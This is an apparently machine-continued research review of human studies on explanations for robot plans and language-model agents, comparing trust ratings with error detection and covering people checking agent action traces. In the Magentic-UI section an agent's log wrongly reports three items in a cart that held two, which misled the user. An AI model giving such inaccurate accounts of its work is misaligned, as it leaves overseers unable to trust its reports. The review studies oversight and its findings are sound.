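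Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, also gave people an explanation before the task, but found no overall effect on trust. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a map on the table beside them. They had to press a button if the robot entered certain squares, such as the comets on a map of space. Half also learned that the robot's program was meant to avoid those squares. Each person watched three runs, one with no error, one with an early error and one with a late error, and thought each run involved a different robot.

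The explanation did not significantly change how quickly people reported errors, and nearly everyone reported them quickly and accurately. This was a weak test of whether explanations help people detect errors, because the researchers had told everyone what counted as an error and anyone who looked at the map could see when one occurred. The explanation also had no clear overall effect on trust ratings. Errors lowered those ratings, according to the detailed results, although Rosenthal and Carter write in their introduction that errors did not lower trust.

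However, the explanation may have affected people's attention at first. On the first two maps, people who received it pressed more keys in Snake and lost less often, but the difference had disappeared by the third map. The overall pattern was significant for both measures (p = .045 and .014), although the differences on individual maps were not. Rosenthal and Carter regard attention to the game as a sign of trust in the robot. By that measure, the explanation briefly raised trust without improving error detection, but the questionnaires did not show the increase. Looking away from the robot apparently did no harm here, but it could if errors were harder to see.

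### When trust and detection separate

An explanation that is the same for right and wrong recommendations doesn't help people tell the two apart unless it directs them to other evidence, but it can still change how much they trust the machine. This is the most likely reason for the unwarranted trust that Dzindolet and colleagues found. A robot's appearance can have a similar effect. In the first mission of the experiment with military students, those whose robot looked like a machine trusted it more than those whose robot looked like a dog (4.39 versus 3.58), but its appearance did not significantly affect their decisions.

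People are less likely to trust a system too much when they quickly suffer from its mistakes. Those who heard two readings from the faulty scout trusted it no more than those who heard only verdicts, probably because they kept dying in buildings it had declared safe. Someone who approves a plan and learns the outcome weeks later, or never, doesn't get that quick feedback. Their own confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, as it was in the temporal-logic experiment even for people familiar with formal methods.

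People learn less from feedback about detecting errors when errors are rare. If trust depends on a team's overall success, an explanation can raise trust by helping people accept good recommendations faster and more often, even if they still miss the same share of bad ones. This would explain the pooled Australian results. The scout was wrong in one building out of six, so people who missed its errors soon noticed the consequences. With one error in a thousand, two supervisors could have almost identical records and trust the machine equally, even if only one of them would catch the error.

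The source of the error also matters. The scout's explanations worked because one part was broken and another still detected the danger. If the microphone had failed too, the readings would have agreed and the robot would have reported high confidence in a wrong verdict. Similarly, at the depot, a confidence figure calculated from the planner's model would be as high for the overweight truck as for the van.

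## Ratings of understanding, preference and workload

Several studies that vary the level of detail in plan explanations rely mainly on people's reports of how well they understood an explanation, which version they liked and how hard they had to work. These reports are much easier to collect than evidence that an explanation helps people catch errors, which requires a system with known faults and enough cases to count the misses. The value of these studies depends on how closely the reports match what people can do.

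### Three common questionnaires

Zhou (2023), in *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, used the three kinds of questionnaire that are common in this research. Several of the studies below adapted Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale.

| Questionnaire | Sample item | Why a good score may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation satisfaction scale | "The explanation provides sufficient detail" | People may not know about the detail that would have exposed the error |
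| NASA-TLX (workload) | "How mentally demanding was the task?" | People who skip the checking also find the task easy |
| Trust scale | "I am wary of the bot" (scored in reverse) | The bot may not deserve the trust |

NASA-TLX has six items: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In the full version, people also compare the items in pairs and say which mattered more to their workload. If $r_i$ is the rating on item $i$, and $w_i$ is the number of the 15 comparisons in which a person picked that item, the two versions of the score are

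$$W_{\text{simple}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} r_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i .$$

Zhou used the simple average to keep the questionnaire short, but opposite changes can cancel out in an average. If a fuller explanation raised mental demand from 40 to 60 and lowered frustration from 60 to 40, the average would stay the same.

### Fewer and more abstract messages

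*Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) combined NASA-TLX with a task in which online participants played someone trapped in an office building after an earthquake. A robot that knew what had changed explained the way out. After each explanation, participants named the next action in the plan and then judged whether the robot was behaving as they expected. The researchers had inserted random actions, so 3 of the 36 actions were wrong.

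One version of the robot explained hierarchically, starting with a general cause, such as a power cut that accounts for both a locked door and a dead elevator. It added details only where the person would still not understand its action. The two comparison versions gave the changes one at a time, one in an order meant to be easy to follow and the other spread over the plan.

| Method | Explanations per scenario | Match with people's answers | Actions people questioned |
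|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 4.3 | 94% | 3.2 |
| Spread over the plan | 9.3 | 87% | 4.7 |
| In a helpful order | 9.0 | 78% | 7.2 |

People also reported the least mental demand and time pressure with the hierarchical version. Ratings and performance therefore seem to agree, but the performance measures are hard to interpret. The reported "accuracy" is how often the method's output matched people's answers. The number of actions people questioned is more informative. Only three actions were wrong, so people who questioned an average of 7.2 must have doubted at least four sound ones. An average of 3.2 is close to the true number, but it doesn't show that people picked the three wrong actions.

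The hierarchical version was less than half as long as the others, so the lower workload may come from having less to read rather than from abstraction. The researchers also discarded responses that took more than four minutes, leaving 54 of 68. This may have removed more of the people who struggled with the longer versions.

Short explanations also scored highest in a small study from Naples, but its score combined ratings with performance. Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, showed people videos of a robot moving and folding cloths, with captions such as "Placing the cloth" or "Placing the cloth on the left side". People earned up to six points for putting clips in the right order and up to two for answers about the robot's intention and their own confidence. The averages were 7.2 with short captions, 6.6 with none and 5.8 with detailed ones. None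 of the differences was significant, with only 10 people in the short-caption group and 14 in the detailed one. The combined score also doesn't show whether the people who felt confident had ordered the clips correctly.

### When people rate longer explanations higher

Other studies found that people gave lower ratings to explanations with less in them. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 online workers to rate explanations of a robot's routes on three grid maps. The fullest list of moves covered the whole route. A shorter one covered only the critical decisions, those where the choice of move makes a real difference. In symbols, a square $s$ is critical if

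$$\max_a \omega(s,a) - \min_a \omega(s,a) > \alpha,$$

where $\omega(s,a)$ is the expected result of move $a$, such as the distance still to travel, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designer picks. In the researchers' example, going east from one square leaves an expected distance of 5.7 squares and going south leaves 9.7. The difference is 4, so with a threshold of 0 the explanation includes this move. For that route, the short version named four moves instead of seven and added that all other decisions led to equivalent routes.

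People said they understood the short version less well and trusted it less, though they spent less time on it. When asked to choose, 58 percent preferred the full list and 26 percent the short one. But the map already showed the route, so the three extra moves in the full list told people little that they could not already see. Chen and colleagues suggest that the full list only seemed to give more support for the route. They did not test whether people understood the explanations, and their significance test covers all seven types of explanation at once, including no explanation, so it does not isolate the effect of shortening the list.

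Giving reasons had a clearer benefit. People rated their understanding higher when the robot said it was moving east "because it leads to the shortest route" than when it only announced the move. This reason also raised trust. A reason about keeping future routes flexible barely raised trust, perhaps because its connection to reaching the destination is less obvious.

*Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at which details people value. The study used software that infers events such as illegal fishing or heavy fog from a chain of facts and rules. The fullest explanation reproduced the whole chain. Simpler versions left out repeated statements, the rules that connected facts to conclusions, background knowledge, or a combination of these. In the main analysis, 111 online workers compared explanations in pairs and rated both on five items from the satisfaction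 scale.

People usually rated the more complex explanation higher, but the fullest version did no better than the one without repetitions. The connecting rules were the most valuable addition. Five defense experts did a similar task, and one pointed out that the software's definition of illegal fishing need not involve any fish, so its conclusion made little sense without the rule. Background knowledge sometimes helped, but people saw no use in being told that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25.

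Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preferences rather than whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. Showing the versions side by side probably also made the shorter explanations look worse than they would in use, because participants could see what had been left out. A supervisor who receives only the shorter version would not know what is missing. At the depot, people might well rate the full delivery plan above the abstract one and still overlook the bridge limit in step 7.

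### Matching detail to skill

If preferences differ between people, designers might give experts more detail and beginners less. Zhou tested this idea in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Forty-two people each played two rounds of a search-and-rescue game with a software teammate. In one round, the teammate reported what it had found, such as a large rock, and suggested what to do, such as removing it together. In the other, it also said whether it could do the job alone, how many seconds cooperation would save and what it would do next.

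Zhou sorted people into 14 beginners, 16 intermediate players and 12 experts by their practice-round scores and how often they played video games. The table gives the p-values for the effect of the amount of information and for whether that effect depended on skill.

| Measure | Amount of information | Dependence on skill |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | .98 | .23 |
| Team score | .96 | .41 |
| Satisfaction | .24 | .37 |
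| Trust | .48 | .08 |

The thesis therefore provides no evidence that matching detail to skill helps, though groups this small could have hidden a moderate benefit. The level of detail also had little chance to matter in this task because, as Zhou notes, people could do much of the work without the teammate, and the shorter messages already contained what they needed. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

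The answers about preference show how unreliable such reports can be. Of the 28 people who explained why they preferred one teammate, 12 gave reasons unrelated to the explanations, such as that it moved faster or seemed smarter, even though the two teammates differed only in their messages. Zhou also reports that one-sixth of the participants preferred the more detailed teammate, but the percentages for the three skill groups imply more than a third, so it is unclear from the thesis which teammate people liked better.

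People who reported a higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations (p < .001), although the amount of information had no clear effect on either rating. People may partly blame the explanation when a task is hard.

### Explaining why one plan is worse than another

Some people want to know why a planner rejected an alternative they had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched plans for tasks they knew well. All but 11 were "why" questions, whereas most of the questions about StarCraft were about what was happening. People who already know what a plan contains apparently want reasons more than description.

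The researchers then built software that answers such questions with a second plan. If a warehouse employee asks why the robot does not unload a certain pallet, the software adds the unloading as a requirement, plans again and shows the result. In a study, 20 volunteers saw such pairs of plans side by side. For half of them, the changes were shown in color and the costs were highlighted.

The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The published p-value, about one in ten million, is consistent with a calculation that counted every questionnaire answer separately rather than 20 people, so it overstates the certainty. People with highlighting also asked more questions (5.1 on average, compared with 3.7), but Krarup and colleagues did not test whether they understood the plans better or could improve them. Several satisfied users still wanted the rules behind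 a plan or the logic behind an action, which a second plan does not supply.

In the later study, Krarup and colleagues reversed the roles and had 20 people write the explanations. In each of four tasks, participants saw an optimal plan and then learned that an added requirement had made the plan slower or impossible. They explained why, producing 160 explanations in total. The researchers looked for abstractions in these texts, meaning conditions that the writer gave as a reason and that one could delete from the planning problem. They measured how much of the difference in plan quality each deletion removed:

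$$\text{convergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{difference after the deletion}}{\text{original difference}}.$$

Suppose the original plan takes 30 minutes and the plan with the added requirement takes 50. If both plans take 30 minutes when the bridge's weight limit is removed, the limit explains the whole difference and the convergence is 1. If ignoring the loading time reduces the difference from 20 minutes to 15, the convergence is 0.25.

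The researchers found at least one abstraction in 94 percent of the explanations. Almost any specific reason refers to a condition that could be deleted, so this high figure is not very surprising. The writers' choice of abstractions is more informative. Of the 265 abstractions, 60 percent accounted for the whole difference, and most of those did so without changing the quality of the original plan. People evidently tend to look for the decisive constraint.

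They did not always find it, and forty-eight of the abstractions had nothing to do with the difference. More than half of these concerned one satellite plan, where many people attributed the difference to the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. The satellite could do this while carrying out other actions, so it added no time.

The study therefore shows how people explain plans. Its participants received no explanations and did not have to find a fault. They knew from the start which plan was worse, whereas someone checking a plan has to discover that something is wrong before looking for the reason.

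The word "abstraction" also means something different here. A person explaining why the depot's truck cannot deliver the medicine would mention the bridge limit, and the researchers would code this as an abstraction because deleting the limit removes the problem. An abstract description of the plan leaves the limit out. The result therefore supports explanations that name the decisive constraint, but not summaries that omit it.

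### Ratings and predictions compared with real decisions

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, directly tested how well ratings reflect performance. Participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. The explanations either listed the ingredients the AI had recognized or showed four plates it had classed as similar. The task involved no plan, and the explanations differed in type rather than level of detail, but the questionnaires resemble those in the planning studies.

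In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. This is a form of forward prediction, and the researchers call it a proxy task because it stands in for the decisions people would make with the AI's help. In the second experiment, 65 people saw the AI's advice with explanations and gave their own answers.

| | Example plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
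| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, 1–5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with its advice** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, 1–5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |

People who had to make the decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient list but caught more of the AI's errors with the example plates (p = .01). Sensitivity ($d'$), calculated from these averages, is about 1.1 with the plates and 0.8 with the list. A designer who followed the ratings from the second experiment would therefore have chosen the explanation with which people missed more errors.

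The ratings from the first experiment happened to favor the type of explanation that was better for catching errors, but people's predictions were almost equal for the two types, even when the AI's explanation was wrong (40 and 41 percent). Overall accuracy in the second experiment did not differ significantly between the types either, because wrong advice was less common than right advice. The prediction results were therefore consistent with overall accuracy but did not reveal the difference in error detection.

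Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the AI's explanations when asked to predict what it will do, but can skip them when making a decision. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredient list more mentally demanding, and those in the second may have avoided that effort by accepting the AI's advice. This is a conjecture, because the researchers did not measure how closely participants read the explanations. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

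When 11 other people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the example plates, as participants had in the prediction experiment. Speaking may have made them examine the explanations more carefully, but they were also mostly graduate students, who may have differed from the online workers in other ways. In the tank game, students had to write down a reason for every prediction, which could also have made them pay more attention to the explanations than they would in ordinary use.

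### Where ratings and performance agree

The studies of plans, robots and other agents that collected both kinds of measure give mixed results.

| Study | Comparison | Ratings | Performance | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama | Hierarchical vs. one change at a time | Lower workload | Fewer actions questioned, close to the true number | Agree |
| LeMasurier and colleagues | False assumption vs. failed action | Higher trust | Better diagnosis | Agree |
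| Kumar, Keidar and Edan | Stepwise instructions vs. one sentence | Higher trust | Fewer collisions | Agree |
| Wang and colleagues, faulty scout | Confidence figure vs. verdict only | Higher trust | Better decisions | Agree |
| Zhou | More vs. less information | No clear change | No clear change | Agree |
| Madumal and colleagues | Causal explanation vs. relevant quantity | More satisfying, but not clearly more helpful | Better predictions | Partly |
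| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | More vs. less detail | Higher trust, lower workload | Fewer good plans rejected, no change for bad ones | Partly |
| Wang and colleagues, military students | Confidence figure vs. verdict only | Higher rated understanding | Better decisions, worse diagnosis | Partly |
| Edmonds and colleagues | Text summary vs. none | No increase in trust | Better predictions | Diverge |
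| Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues | High vs. low detail, first round | Similar satisfaction | More objects placed correctly | Diverge |
| Zhang and colleagues | Based on the policy tree vs. moves alone | No clear preference | Better predictions | Diverge |
| Siu and colleagues | English vs. formulas | Tendency to prefer English | No clear change | Diverge |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Plain-language rules vs. decision tree | Language more useful | Worse predictions | Diverge |

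These studies are not a random sample, so the number of rows in each category is little guide to how often ratings mislead in general. In most cases where ratings and performance diverged, one changed and the other did not change significantly, which can happen by chance in small studies. The strongest evidence against ratings comes from the decision tree, the military students' diagnoses and the food decisions, where ratings and performance moved in opposite directions. Ratings agreed with performance in the scout and robot-steering tasks, perhaps because people quickly saw the results of relying on an explanation.

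Ratings can still help predict whether people will use an explanation, which a compulsory test cannot measure. Some of the Australian students, for example, never asked for the more detailed display. A designer who learns that people find such a display tiresome has a reason to redesign it, even if it improves the decisions of those who read it.

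## Checking the plans and action traces of language-model agents

Most people in the studies so far judged short plans, often with faults that researchers had built in. Language-model agents produce much longer records and make their own mistakes. In such an agent, a language model chooses an action, such as a click, a search or a command, and then uses the result to choose the next one. Its plan is usually a list of steps in ordinary prose. Software can check a classical plan against the preconditions of each action, but a prose plan rarely states any, so the user must do much of the checking. Many of these agents therefore provide an action trace, which records the steps they took and the reasons they gave.

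Agents recover from many of their mistakes before the task ends. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of web and desktop tasks, and the agents later recovered from 725 of them without help. The share ranged from a third to two-thirds across four agents. In one case, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field, then reopened the airline's site four steps later. Someone who reads a full trace therefore has to work out which steps were wrong and whether the agent recovered from them.

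### Errors that people missed in full traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once. They could read its plan, an account of every action, and summaries of groups of actions. They could also watch the browser, look through screenshots, and step in and make changes.

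| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people realized that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and one of them learned this from a question the agent asked.

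The one wrong pizza order shows a different problem, because the log itself was wrong. The person had added side dishes, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart, and believed it. The cart contained only two, which a more careful reading of the log would not have revealed.

Some wrong results involved problems that participants had noticed. One person saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway, and another considered five of six recipes good enough. Three people noticed that aquarium prices varied by day, but they wanted to handle this in different ways, so the right answer depended partly on the user. The study also had no comparison group, so it shows that people miss errors when they have a full trace, but not whether they would miss fewer with a shorter one.

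### Three summaries of a finished task

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a trace. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether answers the agent had already produced were correct, using one of the three summaries for each trace. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with links from key phrases to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark for each one completed. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that someone buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests. The full trace was always available too.

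The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct judgments:

| Summary | Wrong answers | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People with the specification caught the most errors without rejecting any right answers, so they were not simply more suspicious. But each type of summary came with its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. If one of the flowchart's two errors was hard to spot, that alone could explain why it came last. People also took over two minutes longer with the specification and consulted the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. Some of the specification's advantage may come from this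 extra checking.

The participants' reasons make the flowchart's poor result more plausible. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited the right website and looked up a price, but not that it read the wrong price. The abstract description of the depot's plan hid the plan's fault in the same way. The specification directed people to the result rather than the process, and one participant valued it for showing what the agent could not find.

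On average, people liked the specification best and the full trace least. But some of them also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and the full trace came first because of its detail. Opinions varied widely, and some people found the specification confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events.

### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

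Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, with a suggested limit of five minutes each. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, which removes the main weakness of the second study.

They report the differences as Hedges' $g$, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. This makes it possible to compare effects on seconds with effects on rating points. For two separate sets of answers,

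$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\,df - 1}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s},$$

where $s$ is the typical spread within each set and $df$ is the total number of answers minus two. The bracket reduces the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate standardized differences. For example, people who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. The spread was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

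| Measure | Trace only | Trace with checklist | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers, 1–7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, 1–7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

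The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the checklist did not improve error detection. Accuracy rose slightly because people rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the checklist.

With 12 people, even large effects are hard to estimate precisely. If two groups have $n$ people each, the standard error of the effect size $g$ is roughly $\sqrt{2/n}$ for small effects. With 12 people per group, this is about 0.4, so a 95 percent interval extends about 0.8 in each direction. An estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with anything from a small harm to a very large benefit. To narrow the interval to 0.2 in each direction, a study would need about 190 people per group. Comparing the same people under both conditions can reduce this number, but that doesn't help with the results for found and missed errors, because different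 people found different errors.

The gain in speed is only suggestive because its interval includes zero and the comparison covers only 13 successful searches with each display, which may have involved different tasks. The interval for the difference in confidence when people missed an error barely excludes zero. It also appears to have been calculated as if the 11 answers from each display came from different people. If some people missed several errors, the true uncertainty is larger.

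If the rise in confidence is real, it matters because it made confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.0 when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong, so they could have used doubt as a reason to check again. With the checklist, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.8.

The check marks are a likely cause. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a green mark. The scout robot's confidence figures, by contrast, could fall when its sensors disagreed. Participants with the checklist still tended to verify the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They were free to use the browser, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays that would appear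 if people had less time.

### Finding the failed step in a coding agent's trace

A graph of the agent's steps did much better in a study of coding agents. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduced VibeTrace, which draws the agent's actions as connected nodes. Larger nodes are actions that took longer, and red nodes are actions that failed. The study compared these graphs with the plain text logs of OpenCode, a coding agent, using ten traces from real sessions. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered one multiple-choice question per trace, using graphs for five traces and logs for the other five.

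People got 95 percent of the questions right with the graphs and 76 percent with the logs (p < .01). They also took less time, averaging 44 seconds with the graphs and 100 with the logs. Each trace appeared in both formats, so differences in difficulty between the traces should not explain the result.

However, this was only partly a test of error finding, because the overall score combines questions about what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it. Questions about an error's location also revealed that an error existed, which users of a real agent often don't know.

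Different types of error may explain why a graph helped here while the flowchart did poorly in the web-browsing study. A failed command leaves a record, which software can color red. The web agent, however, could complete every action successfully and still give a wrong answer because it had used an estimated price or overlooked a recipe. A graph of successful steps doesn't show such errors and may make the process look sounder than it was.

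Red marks can also draw attention to errors that no longer matter. In one user's project, a graph marked three failures. The first was a temporary limit on web searches, which the agent got past. The other two occurred because the agent lacked permission to write files, and they prevented it from producing the web page the user had requested. The user had to read the details to find out which failures mattered.

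This example comes from a separate study in which eight experienced users tried the whole system. They gave it 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire and said it made errors easier to locate. The study had no comparison group and did not measure how many errors the users found.

### Editing a plan before it runs

Users can avoid some of this searching if they correct the plan before the agent acts on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person used an assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current language models. It wrote a plan with numbered steps and substeps, then turned each main step into one action.

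About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the plan ran. Separately, about half could supervise the execution and approve or change each action. Three of the original plans were sound and three had flaws. In the currency task, for instance, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions into one step, so the assistant would carry out only one of them. A tutorial had explained that each step could contain only one action.

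The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. In the table, the ranges cover the groups that did and did not supervise execution, and the last column includes only people who could not edit.

| Task | Original plan | After editing | People who trusted the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 80–89% |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 79–89% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 90–97% |
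| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% |

Editing improved only the currency plan. It significantly lowered the quality of the TV repair plan and all three sound plans, and it lowered average quality overall. The test design explains part of this decline, because plans that already had the top rating could only stay the same or get worse. But people also failed to repair most of the flaws. The original currency plan never led to the right result, and when people could edit it, it led to the right result only 10 to 13 percent of the time. These figures may make editing look better than it was, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, which was possible only through editing.

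People also trusted the flawed plans almost as readily as the sound ones. Those who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13 percent of each kind, which gives a sensitivity ($d'$) of about zero. Being able to edit did not help people judge which plans to trust, and in the alarm task it made their judgments significantly worse.

The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it counts any plan rated below 5 as one that people should distrust. When the assistant ran the credit card plan without supervision, it got the right result 78 percent of the time, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The trip plan had the top rating, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and only 6 percent of unsupervised runs succeeded. The currency plan is a clearer test because it failed every time, and at least 80 percent of the people who could not change it trusted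 it.

In the trip task, supervising the execution raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent among people with the original plan, but most of those who supervised still let the wrong itinerary through. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit and supervise got the right result 56 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people who could do neither. Editing increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

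### Better editing tools

More convenient tools might reduce that effort and make repairs more successful. He, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* with plans that divide a task among specialized agents, such as one for searching and one for arithmetic. Each plan appears as a graph with a node for each subtask.

Thirteen employees of a research laboratory each worked on eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. They were given plans that could contain errors and had to revise them and get the right answer. For four questions, they had basic tools for editing single nodes or connections and asking a language model to revise the whole plan. For the other four, they could also ask for changes to a selected part, or have steps merged or split automatically.

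| Measure | Basic tools | Additional tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 71% | 63% |
| Plan completeness, 0–3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Time per question | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Mental effort of editing the graph, 1–7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The additional tools made editing feel easier but did not improve the results. The difference in right answers (37 of 52 compared with 33 of 52) could easily be chance, and the completeness scores were already close to the maximum. The study measured repair but not error detection, so it does not show whether people who gave a wrong answer overlooked the fault or noticed it but failed to fix it.

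A separate test without users suggests that the repairs themselves sometimes failed. The researchers gave a language model faulty plans for math problems, along with correct instructions for repairing them. Plans led to the right answer 84 percent of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 55 percent when it rewrote just the selected part without seeing the rest. A user could therefore identify the fault correctly and still end up with a broken plan, so each repair needs checking too. The researchers observed that as sessions went on, tired participants began to accept plausible results without looking at the intermediate steps.

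### Choosing between two plans

An agent could also offer several plans and let the user pick one, which takes less effort than editing. This works only if people can tell which plan is better. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered math and trivia questions by following plans that language models had written. For each of 300 questions, people saw two plans and chose the one they expected to help more. They then received one of the two at random, regardless of their choice.

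A helpful plan was one that led people to the right answer quickly. Because nobody used both plans for the same question, the researchers had to allow for differences in skill. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that person $j$ answers correctly with question and plan $i$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

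Here $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and $\gamma_i$ is how strongly success depends on skill. Suppose $\gamma_i$ and $\theta_j$ are both 1. If the difficulty is 1 with plan A and 0 with plan B, the person has a 50 percent chance of success with A and 73 percent with B, so B is more helpful. The full model also accounts for how long people took to answer correctly.

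The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52 percent of the math questions and 56 percent of the trivia questions, when guessing would give 50 percent. Only about seven people used each plan on average, so the researchers will sometimes have labeled the wrong plan as more helpful, which may explain some of the poor agreement. But people who happened to receive the plan they had chosen were also rarely faster or more accurate than people who received the one they had turned down, and this comparison does not depend on those labels.

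People tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. These plans were more helpful in trivia, but in math the number of steps made no clear difference. Other faults appeared only when someone tried the plan. One trivia question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. Most people preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but the search tool led one person who used that plan to an irrelevant page. The plan with two smaller searches worked for everyone who used it.

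These participants carried out the plans themselves, whereas a user who approves an agent's plan leaves that to the agent. Balepur and colleagues also gave the plans to an agent built on the language model GPT-4o. The plan people preferred worked better for the agent in 55 percent of math questions and 49 percent of trivia questions. People had chosen plans for their own use, so they might do better if asked to choose for an agent. They would still have to anticipate problems that a written plan does not show, such as a failed search.

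## Participants, tasks and sample sizes

Most participants were students or online workers who made small decisions, such as which of two vehicles to send. The table lists the main studies. In the reward column, a dash means it is unclear whether participants were rewarded for correct answers.

| Study | Task | Choices or length | Participants | Number | Reward for being right | Performance measured |
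|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Predict a tank's target | 4 targets, 14 decisions | Students, no computer science majors | 124 | — | Yes |
| Madumal and colleagues | Predict a StarCraft II agent | Short list, 8 predictions | Recruited online | 120 | Points | Yes |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Predict a car's moves | 5 options, 4 clips | Online workers | 231 | — | Yes |
| Edmonds and colleagues | Predict a bottle-opening robot | 8 actions at each step | Students | 150 | — | Yes |
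| Siu and colleagues | Check rules for a robot team | 3 answers, 30 cases | 13 of them familiar with formal methods | 62 | Pay per right answer | Yes |
| Khanna, Dodge and colleagues | Find faults in an agent's forecasts | 2 decisions, 10 faults | Strategy-game players | 65 | — | Yes |
| Das and colleagues | Diagnose a robot's failures | 6 causes, 18 failures | Online workers | 70 | — | Yes |
| Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues | Help a robot fill a shelf | 3 kinds of failure, 4 rounds | People new to working with robots | 55 | — | Yes |
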